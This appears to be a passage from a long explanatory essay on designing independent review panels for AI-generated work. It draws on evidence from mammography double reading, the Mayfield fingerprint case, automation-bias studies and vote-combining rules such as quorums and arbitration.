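In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and other researchers studied more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that a group's pooled verdicts were better than those of its best doctor only when the members were similarly accurate. This held for groups of different sizes, whether or not the best doctor was outstanding.

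*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough figure for "similarly". Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had each checked 300 lower-back X-rays for serious abnormalities, such as tumours and fractures, and 14 had each checked 100 lower-back MRI scans. The researchers scored each reader with Youden's index, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reader who catches 70% of abnormalities and has a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.60.

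For every possible group of three, the researchers used 70% of the scans to identify the best reader and measure how far apart the members' scores were. They then compared that reader with the group's majority verdict on the other 30%. The majority did better when the members' scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and worse when they differed by more. A reader who catches 50% of abnormalities with 7% false alarms scores 0.43, which is 0.17 below the reader who scores 0.60, so that pair is right at the limit. The limit comes from 27 readers in two tests, so organisers can use it as a guide, but it may differ in other settings.

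The limit applies only to majority votes. When one reviewer's report is enough to flag a possible error, a weak reviewer can't outvote anyone. A panel looking for subtle errors can therefore include a mediocre reviewer with unusual knowledge, provided someone has time to check that reviewer's reports.

### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Organisers sometimes have to choose reviewers without any items whose correct verdict they know. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that they can often pick out the accurate ones by how much they agree with everyone else. Take a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who is right with probability a and a colleague who is independently right with probability c. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

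probability of agreement = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If the colleague is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The difference in agreement between two reviewers equals the difference in their accuracy multiplied by 2c − 1, where c is the colleague's accuracy. This factor is positive when c is above one half, so the more accurate reviewer agrees more often. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the more accurate reviewer agrees less often, on 42% of questions compared with 48% for the other reviewer.

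Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using 101 radiologists, 40 dermatologists, 90 people forecasting political events and 99 people judging which of two cities is larger. The correlation between accuracy and average agreement was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other groups. Accurate people tended to give the same answers, while inaccurate people made many different mistakes. Between 20 and 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers.

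Selecting experts for their agreement with other reviewers has a serious weakness for subtle errors, which by definition most reviewers miss. Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement no longer identified the people who were right in cases where the majority was wrong. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, ten of which contain a subtle error, and a typical reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reports 5% of the sound steps. An expert who catches 80% of the errors, with the same false-alarm rate, would agree with the typical reviewer on about 85% of steps. Someone who reported nothing would agree on 92.5%, so an organiser selecting for agreement would choose that person over the expert.

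The typical reviewer in this example is right about 88.5% of the steps, well over half. The ranking still fails because the formula assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on every item, while these reviewers are right about most sound steps and wrong about most faulty ones. Selecting for agreement would also favour people who miss the same errors, but when one report is enough to flag an error, a panel needs people who miss different ones.

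Agreement can still help an organiser weed out careless reviewers if most of the panel can judge the items correctly. For subtle errors, checking the reports that only one reviewer makes is more useful. A reviewer whose lone reports are usually right is worth keeping, however often they disagree with the others.

### Selecting the panel

Planted errors test candidates better than agreement between them does, because the planted errors can include ones that most candidates will miss. The organiser can appoint the strongest candidate first, then add whoever catches the most planted errors that the chosen members missed, relative to their fee.

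A short test exaggerates the top scorer's skill. If eight candidates who each catch 50% of errors in the long run take a test with 20 planted errors, the best score will average about 66%. A second test with new errors will show how much of the lead was luck. The tests should also count false alarms. In Duijm and colleagues' study, the radiologists who referred more women also tended to catch more cancers, with a correlation of 0.75, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have been differences in caution.

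Years of experience are a poor substitute for testing candidates. Duijm and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a radiologist had been reading screening mammograms and how many cancers they detected (a correlation of 0.06). All eight radiologists had at least three years' experience and read more than 6,500 mammograms a year, so the result may not apply to beginners. In Piepkorn and colleagues' study of skin growths, the specialists were more accurate than the non-specialists but had less experience. Only 12% of the specialists had interpreted such growths for 20 years or more, compared with 42% of the non-specialists. But these growths made up at least a tenth of the caseload for 95% of the specialists, compared with 34% of the non-specialists. When there is no time for a test, an organiser should ask candidates what they work on now before asking how long they have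 worked.

The organiser can also use test results for each type of error to divide the work. In the solvent report, the first statistician and the chemist would catch about 80 of the 100 errors if both read everything. If each read only the part they know, they would catch 78 in half the reading time. Another statistician and another chemist of the same ability could use the time saved to read the same parts. The four would catch about 95 errors if their misses were independent, or about 88 if the misses of experts in the same field had a correlation of 0.4.

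Dividing a document this way leaves nobody responsible for errors that involve both parts, such as a sound statistical test applied to the wrong chemical measurement. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole document and check that each part uses the other's results correctly.

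## Keeping the reviewers independent

Reviewers with different strengths can still endorse the same mistake if one influences another. A second reviewer adds less after seeing the first verdict, after reading the AI system's own argument, or when counting on somebody else to be careful. Hiding one reviewer's verdict from another is fairly easy. In a Dutch breast-screening programme, pairs of radiologists caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict and 76% when they could. Hiding the AI system's answer is harder, because that is usually what the reviewers are checking.

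### The Madrid fingerprint

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint they had found on a plastic bag. An FBI examiner named Green searched a database covering more than 47 million people and decided the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and an expert appointed by the court also endorsed the match. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was free the next day. The US Justice Department's inspector general investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

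Green had charted 15 places where a ridge in the print appeared to end, split or form a dot, and seemed to match a feature on Mayfield's finger. Investigators could check each one once they had Daoud's prints. The chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reports that five of the 15 features did not exist. None of those five was among the seven features Green had coded for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print. The inspector general concluded that Green had reasoned backwards, finding in a blurred image what he had already seen in Mayfield's clear one. Green also reclassified four of the features he had coded earlier, changing a ridge ending to a split or the reverse. His original reading had been correct in three of the four cases.

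The reason the other examiners agreed with him is less clear. An international panel of seven fingerprint experts thought knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later checks, but the inspector general did not find enough evidence for this. John Massey, who verified the match, declined to be interviewed and left no notes. However, he had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. The unit chief, Wieners, admitted his high regard for both men had biased him, but he was not the formal verifier and had only looked over their results.

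The inspector general also gave weight to the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, making the same mistake with no reason to protect the FBI. But Moses knew the FBI's verdict, and he later said the number of matching features made his mind shift "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that even a reviewer with no loyalty to the first examiners can repeat their mistake, but it can't show that knowing the verdict was harmless. Blinded examiners might still have made the same error, because the two men's fingerprints were unusually alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions.

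The FBI's general record is more worrying than this one case. Verifiers always knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and they hardly ever disagreed. Wieners had not settled any disputes since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Disagreeing was also awkward, since a supervisor would then have to decide who was right. The inspector general pointed out that the lack of disputes could mean the first examiners were careful, or that the second check was catching few errors. An organiser could find out which by occasionally giving the verifiers a match known to be wrong.

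The FBI had an early chance to correct the error. On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported that it disagreed, at least provisionally. Green and Wieners looked at the prints again without finding out why, and the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident". The inspector general thought the FBI laboratory should have found out all the reasons for the Spanish doubts and then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

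### Hiding the first verdict

The best evidence on blinding is *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), a study of 87,487 screening mammograms in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second saw the first's decision only in alternate months. A woman went for further tests if either radiologist was suspicious, and the researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that both radiologists had missed.

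| | Second reader blinded | Second reader knew the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Share of cancers caught | 83% | 76% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Women referred for tests | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |

For every 1,000 women, blinded readers found 0.9 more cancers and made 4.4 more referrals, about five for each extra cancer. The difference in cancers found could be due to chance, but that's unlikely for the difference in the share of cancers caught, which also reflects the cancers that appeared between screenings. Those were rarer after blinded reading.

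By a rough calculation, blinding may have more than doubled the second reader's contribution. In Coolen and colleagues' study from the same region, one radiologist caught 71% of cancers. If that was also true here, a second reader who knew the first verdict added about five percentage points to the detection rate, and a blinded one added about 12.

Results from England are less encouraging. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women at 43 screening centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had passed the scan, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the verdict. The centres found cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86%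 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Blinding slightly reduced recalls in England but increased referrals in the Netherlands. The two countries' rules may explain the difference. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so when a second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, it never reaches anyone who could overrule it. In the Dutch programme nobody could overrule either reader, so making their verdicts more independent led to more referrals, both correct and mistaken. A panel that needs only one reviewer to report an error is closer to the Dutch programme.

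The English comparison is also weaker because most centres blinded either nearly all their second readers or hardly any, so other differences between centres could affect the results. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier verdict to influence them. The Dutch programme switched methods every month, which makes such bias much less likely.

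### Relying on someone else to be careful

Reviewers who never see each other's verdicts may still put in less effort if they know someone else is checking the same work. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automatic system's decisions. Some worked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to judge only the team's result made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Even with both partners' catches combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

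Less effort doesn't fully explain that result. If a person working alone finds 60% of the failures, partners who each find 25% fewer will find 45% each. Together they should still find about 70% if their misses are independent. The pairs may have tended to check the same decisions, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs of them found more failures than one person did.

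People can keep up their effort in a group even without feedback. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which was hidden in visual noise in one image out of ten. In the first experiment, people who believed they were working in pairs but could not see their partner's marks searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, although they knew that only the pair's result would count. One person alone found 40% of the letters and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people each found 40% independently.

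In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by their partner, whom the researchers had scripted to be very reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work, spent 8.9. In the last quarter of the test, the scripted partner missed all nine letters. The second inspectors found an average of three of them, about the same as people working alone. Pairs again did much better than individuals, at 67% compared with 36%. Seeing the marks changed how people worked but did little to reduce detection in this test, although with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

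Cymek suggests that workload may matter, since an earlier experiment with the same design found a large drop in effort among second inspectors who were also doing other tasks. The partner's reputation probably matters too. In a study of people checking documents for errors, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when the first person was less reliable. An eminent first reviewer could therefore lead the second to miss more errors, unless the organiser keeps the first reviewer's name secret.

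Hospitals offer a large test of how well busy people check each other's work. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

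*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) helps to explain why the benefit is so hard to find. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses did one in the great majority of cases. But only 36 of the checks, or 1.0%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse passed on information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking her to confirm that it contained 5 ml. The researchers call this a primed check.

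Where the rules required a check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. But so few doses went without a check that the estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking would have worked better.

Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a check is worthwhile. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself may have done little to reduce errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An organisation that puts this much time into second checks should make sure that the second checker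 works independently of the first.

### Seeing the AI system's answer first

People can rely on a machine much as they rely on a colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot had already inspected their boards, and they could see its marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the test. The robot then missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, so their miss rate was about twice as high.

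The students who worked with the robot still examined almost all of every board and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they looked less attentively. If so, recording how long reviewers spend or which pages they open can't rule out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

The effect can be much larger when the machine gives a definite answer. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

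| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have helped, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure exactly how much harm the wrong ones did. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, which is more than a hospital would tolerate. Still, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

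A wrong suggestion is more dangerous for a panel than you would expect from these averages, because every member sees it, even if the reviewers are kept apart. If three inexperienced radiologists see the same wrong suggestion but are otherwise independent, all three will give the wrong grade 52% of the time. For three very experienced radiologists, the figure is 16%.

The AI system's answer can affect both where people look and how they interpret what they see. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly marked a cancer as clear. They also spent less time looking at the cancer. The Madrid examiner looked closely at the right place, but a computer-selected candidate match changed what he saw there. More time would help reviewers look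 in the right places but might do little to correct how they interpret what they see.

Checking an AI's answer doesn't reliably undo its influence on the reviewer. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants went online to research answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their confidence in its answers rose even when the answers were wrong.

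In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with the model, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no overall difference to accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a panel looking for errors. If reading both arguments raised accuracy by nine points on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong and lowered it by three points on the rest, the average wouldn't change, but the panel would catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

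The participants in these studies had no specialist knowledge of the questions, and experts may be harder to mislead. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, and found that people who had improved on a model's answers were probably using knowledge the model lacked. That is a reason to appoint reviewers who have such knowledge, although they become harder to find as models improve.

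### Whether it helps to judge first

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI system's may not be enough to keep them independent. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system that became less and less reliable. The physicians' performance declined along with the system's, even when they had to make their own classification first. It also declined when they were more accurate than the system and would have done better to ignore it. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the system, which suggests that some of them doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

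Judging first did help the Dutch radiologists, in the sense that a blinded second reader reached a verdict without knowing the first reader's. It may have helped because the Dutch programme acted on each radiologist's verdict as it stood, whereas a physician who makes an initial classification can abandon it after seeing the AI system disagree. If that is why the precaution failed for the physicians, organisers should keep the first verdict and count it, whatever the reviewer decides later. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, since one concerned a colleague's opinion and the other a failing AI system.

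### Setting up the review

Each reviewer should receive a separate copy of the work, without comments, highlighting or other reviewers' names, and should send the report directly to the organiser. Small leaks are easy to overlook. The English screening software replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but the second reader could still find that opinion in the paper notes. Separate copies can't prevent reviewers from missing the same difficult errors, and they are likely to produce more false alarms, as in the Dutch programme.

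The organiser should also remove anything the AI system wrote to support its answer, such as a statement of confidence or a claim to have checked the result. If the task was a short question, reviewers can answer it themselves before they see the system's answer. For a long proof, they can instead write down where they expect the main difficulty and what the proof must establish there. A specialist doing this for ChatGPT's proof about random heat equations would probably have noted that it had to rule out a second equilibrium. Reviewers still have to read the argument, and a fluent one may persuade them anyway.

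**Written verdicts before discussion.** Each report should list the errors found, where they are and why they are errors, and the organiser should save it before reviewers confer. Reviewers can add later changes of mind without deleting the original. Green's coding of the fingerprint for the database search preserved his first impressions, so investigators could see how his reading had shifted. Massey reached the same conclusion, but FBI policy did not require him to record his reasons, so nobody could reconstruct how he reached it. Recording verdicts first protects them from the influence of later discussion, but it can't improve a careless first reading.

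**Reviewers aren't told the size of the panel.** A reviewer who doesn't know whether there are two other reviewers or ten has less reason to leave the work to them. The organiser shouldn't claim that there is only one reviewer, and people who have worked for the organisation before will probably guess the usual number. The evidence for this step is thin, because Cymek's volunteers knew they had a partner and worked just as hard.

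Better evidence supports telling reviewers in advance that they will receive individual feedback. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch also recommends making people feel accountable for their own decisions when they use AI. However, the organiser can't give this feedback without knowing which errors the work contains, and nobody knows that for new work.

**Seeded errors.** Occasionally planting errors makes individual feedback possible and helps keep reviewers alert. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images. Reviewers will mostly stay alert for errors like those they have been shown, so the organiser needs to keep varying the planted errors. Planted errors also can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks.

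Some second reviewers have to see the first review, for example when their task is to check that an author has dealt with the first reviewer's objections. The organiser can test how much the second reviewer defers to the first by occasionally passing on a report that wrongly approves a planted error. If the second reviewer rarely objects to these reports, it would be better to spend the money on a separate review.

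## Combining several verdicts into one decision

After the reviewers submit their separate reports, the organiser has to decide which ones to act on. A majority vote works badly for subtle errors because the reviewers who miss them outvote the few who catch them. If five independent reviewers each catch 40% of errors, a majority vote will catch only 32%. Acting on every report would catch 92%, but would also raise many false alarms. Having someone check each report first is often better, although checkers also reject some correct ones.

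### Counting reports

The simplest rules depend only on how many reviewers reported an item. An organiser can act on any single report, require a majority, or set a quorum, meaning a minimum number of reports. Suppose five reviewers each catch 40% of errors and wrongly report 10% of sound items, and their verdicts are statistically independent. The chance that exactly three report a given error is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 23%, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances that four report it (8%) and that all five do (1%) gives a 32% chance that a majority reports the error.

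| Reports needed before acting | Errors caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 10% |
| At least one of five | 92% | 41% |
| At least two | 66% | 8% |
| At least three (a majority) | 32% | 0.9% |
| At least four | 9% | 0.05% |
| All five | 1% | 0.001% |

With five reviewers, a quorum of two catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer. A majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms but catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would.

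Overall accuracy hides this problem. If 5% of the items are faulty, someone who reported no errors would judge 95% of all items correctly. The majority judges 95.8% correctly, which is only slightly better, although it looks like a large improvement over a single reviewer's 87.5%.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem as the first and simplest of a family of results about how a group's size affects its judgement. The theorem applies when a group decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the group's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below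 one half, that chance falls as the group grows, so a single person does best.

A reviewer's chance of judging correctly, p, differs between sound and faulty items. In the example, p is 0.9 for sound items, so a majority is almost always right about them. For faulty items p is 0.4, and the majority's catch rate falls from 32% with five reviewers to 21% with 15 and 15% with 25. Most reviewers miss subtle errors by definition, so the unfavourable half of the theorem always applies to them, and adding reviewers makes a majority less likely to catch them.

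The theorem also requires independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". They prove a replacement theorem under weaker assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Majority voting also widens the gap between catch rates for easy and hard errors. In the earlier example with catch rates of 90% for easy errors and 10% for hard ones, a majority of five would catch 99% of the easy errors and fewer than 1% of the hard ones.

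### Pooling radiologists' verdicts

Voting has nevertheless worked well in some tests. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 independent verdicts from 101 American radiologists on 182 mammograms. On average, a radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and wanted to recall 33.6% of the women without cancer. The researchers combined the verdicts of random groups of up to 15 radiologists using three different rules, and repeated this 2,500 times for each rule and group size.

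The first rule was a simple majority. The second was a quorum. The researchers used half of the mammograms to measure the group's average catch rate and false-alarm rate, set the threshold midway between the two, and tested the rule on the other half. The third was a weighted quorum, in which a radiologist who was right with probability p had a vote worth log(p / (1 − p)), so someone who is right 90% of the time counts for about 2.6 times as much as someone who is right 70% of the time.

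All three rules caught more cancers than the average radiologist and raised fewer false alarms. On average they also beat the best radiologist in the group on both measures. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority. Most of the benefit came from the first nine radiologists.

This doesn't contradict the example of the five reviewers. In a large group, the share of members who report a real error is close to their average catch rate, and the share who report a sound item is close to their average false-alarm rate. A threshold between those two rates separates most errors from most sound items. The radiologists' rates were 76% and 34%, so a majority threshold of 50% lies between them. The five reviewers' rates are 40% and 10%, both below 50%. The midpoint of their rates is 25%, and a panel of five needs two reports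 to exceed it.

The radiologists gained less than independent readers would have. With the same average rates, a majority of five independent readers would catch 91% of cancers and wrongly recall 21% of healthy women. When Wolf and colleagues adjusted the quorum to keep false alarms near 34%, groups of five caught 86%. When they adjusted it to keep the catch rate near 76%, false alarms fell only to 23%. These gains are still worthwhile, but they are averages, and a majority vote will usually miss a cancer that only a third of radiologists can see.

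Majority voting did more to reduce false alarms than to improve detection when Kurvers and colleagues pooled readings of lower-back X-rays. Groups of three and five readers had significantly fewer false alarms than their average member, but only groups of seven or more had a significantly higher catch rate.

### Arbitration and consensus meetings

When readers disagree about a scan, many European breast-screening programmes have it reviewed again. In arbitration, one or more further experts decide. In a consensus meeting, the original readers discuss the case until they agree. Either method can remove many false alarms without requiring most readers to have noticed a cancer.

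*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone wanted, but it still found 627 cancers that only the second reader had noticed, out of 7,055 in total. These cancer counts exclude any that arbitrators dismissed.

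*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,402 Danish screenings, of which 7,438 went to an arbitrator. The arbitrator was usually one of the most experienced radiologists and could see both earlier verdicts. Arbitrators rejected 52.5% of the false alarms that reached them, but also rejected 8.8% of the cancers. With arbitration, the programme caught 74.0% of cancers, compared with 63.5% for the first reader alone, and had almost the same false-alarm rate.

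In Norway, two radiologists score each scan separately, then discuss it if either has any suspicion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women. The radiologists discussed the scans of about 50,000 women, dismissed 30,242 and recalled the other 19,780, of whom 3,024 had cancer. In 697 of these 3,024 cases, only one radiologist had flagged the scan, so a rule requiring both to flag it would have missed 23% of these cancers.

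Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 394 of the women whose scans the Norwegian radiologists had dismissed, or about one in 77. They found 117 of these cancers before the next screening and 277 at it. Among the women who were recalled, about one in 6.5 had cancer, so the discussions sorted the cases fairly well. The total of 394 also overstates the harm done by the discussions, because about 0.55% of the women whom both radiologists had passed went on to have cancer too. At that rate, about 165 of the dismissed women would have had it anyway. The remaining 230 or so suggest that the suspicion was often justified, though some of those women may simply have been at higher risk.

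A Dutch panel used a more cautious form of arbitration. In Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues' *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (2004), two radiologists disagreed about 332 of 65,779 women and still disagreed about 183 after discussing them. A panel of three radiologists then read those 183 women's scans, and any one of the three could refer a woman. The panel referred 89 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 it did not refer, three had cancer at the disputed spot two years later. Referring those 94 as well would have meant 31 referrals for each of the three cancers, compared with 4.5 for each cancer the panel found.

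Radiologists who reviewed the Dutch radiographers' reports rejected many correct ones, and human reviewers can do the same to an AI system's reports. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's verdict on old scans from two London centres with a Google AI system's verdict. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated, following each centre's normal procedure. The study counted 723 cancers, including those that doctors found only afterwards or at the next screening three years later.

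| First reader paired with | Cancers flagged by either | Cancers recalled after arbitration | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human reader | 55.7% | 48.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| The AI system | 65.4% | 49.2% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair with the AI system flagged about 70 more cancers than the human pair. After arbitration, the difference was about nine cancers, which could easily be chance. The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women with cancer. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall, so they had good reason to be sceptical.

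Some of the 93 dismissals were reasonable too. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI system had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, but the arbitrators still decided against a recall. The system drew a box around the suspicious area without giving a reason or a level of confidence. It also couldn't compare the scan with earlier ones, while the arbitrators could. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change since the previous scan, or may not have understood why the system recommended a recall.

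### Choosing a rule from the costs

The right rule depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the five reviewers examine an analysis with 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong, and someone can check any step they report. The table shows what the checker would find, on average, grouped by how many reviewers reported the step.

| Reviewers reporting the step | Real errors | Sound steps | Steps to check for each real error |
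|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.2 | 321 | 63 |
| Two | 6.9 | 71 | 11 |
| Three | 4.6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Four or five | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Checking a group of steps is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than the number in the last column multiplied by the cost of one check. If a missed error costs $3,000 and a check costs $100, the organisation can afford up to 30 checks for each error, so it should check every step with at least two reports. If a check costs only $20, the organisation can afford 150 and should check every report. It should also check every report if a check costs $100 but a missed error costs $20,000.

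This calculation assumes that the checker is always right and that a false alarm has no consequence beyond the extra check. In medicine, a false alarm may also lead to a biopsy and weeks of worry, which the organisers should count too. A stricter rule is better when errors are rarer. If only two of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the checker would have to go through more than 600 single reports to find one real error.

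The Norwegian figures follow a similar pattern. Among scans that only one radiologist flagged, one in 51 had a cancer found at that screening, compared with one in six when both flagged the scan. Recalling every woman in the first group would have meant many unnecessary recalls, and recalling none would have missed 697 cancers. The radiologists discussed these scans before deciding whom to recall, which reduced the number of recalls to about 13 per cancer. Adding an easier check before a more demanding one can therefore make it practical to follow up reports from a single reviewer.

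### Reports that give a reason

Counting votes makes sense when reviewers can offer only a verdict. But reviewers of a proof, a program or a safety analysis can usually say where the error is and why it is an error, and someone else can then check the reason. If one specialist points out the "almost everywhere" slip in ChatGPT's proof, another mathematician can confirm it by looking up the theorem, even if four other reviewers passed the proof. A wrong sign is just as easy to confirm once someone has located it.

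An arbitrator can be much more accurate when reviewers give reasons that can be checked. Suppose an arbitrator examines every item that any of the five reviewers reported, and is as accurate as the Danish arbitrators, who had only the scan and two verdicts. The panel would then catch 84% of errors and flag 19% of sound items. If stated reasons allowed the arbitrator to confirm 95% of the real errors and reject 95% of the false alarms, the panel would catch 88% of errors and flag only 2% of sound items. The two 95% figures are invented, but no quorum of the same five reviewers comes close to that combination of results.

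Checking a report can also be quicker than reviewing the work from the beginning. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers examined 1,345 extra scans that an AI system had flagged. About 90% of these scans took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Checking a report could save more time in a long proof, because the checker may need to read only the disputed step and whatever it depends on.

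Some disagreements, such as those between pathologists over atypia, cannot be settled by giving reasons. In those cases, using a quorum or recording the disagreement is more useful than asking who is right. Even when a reviewer gives a clear reason, an arbitrator who shares the misconception behind the error may still reject it.

The organiser can reduce that risk by asking whoever dismisses a report to write down why the item is sound. "Nobody else reported it" shouldn't count as a reason, and it helps not to tell the arbitrator how many reviewers reported the error. If the arbitrator can't explain why the reviewer is wrong, the report should stay open and go to someone who knows that part of the subject better.

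## Adding AI reviewers to the panel

An AI system can review a document in minutes, often for a few dollars, and can work well in the first one or two empty places on a panel. Further AI reviewers add little because they miss many of the same errors. In a test on 265 software vulnerabilities, eight AI systems together caught about as many as 2.3 independent ones would have. A person and an AI system tend to make less similar mistakes than two AI systems do, but much of that advantage may disappear if the person sees the AI's answer first.

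### A screening trial with fewer readings

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, provides good evidence that AI can take over part of a reviewer's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

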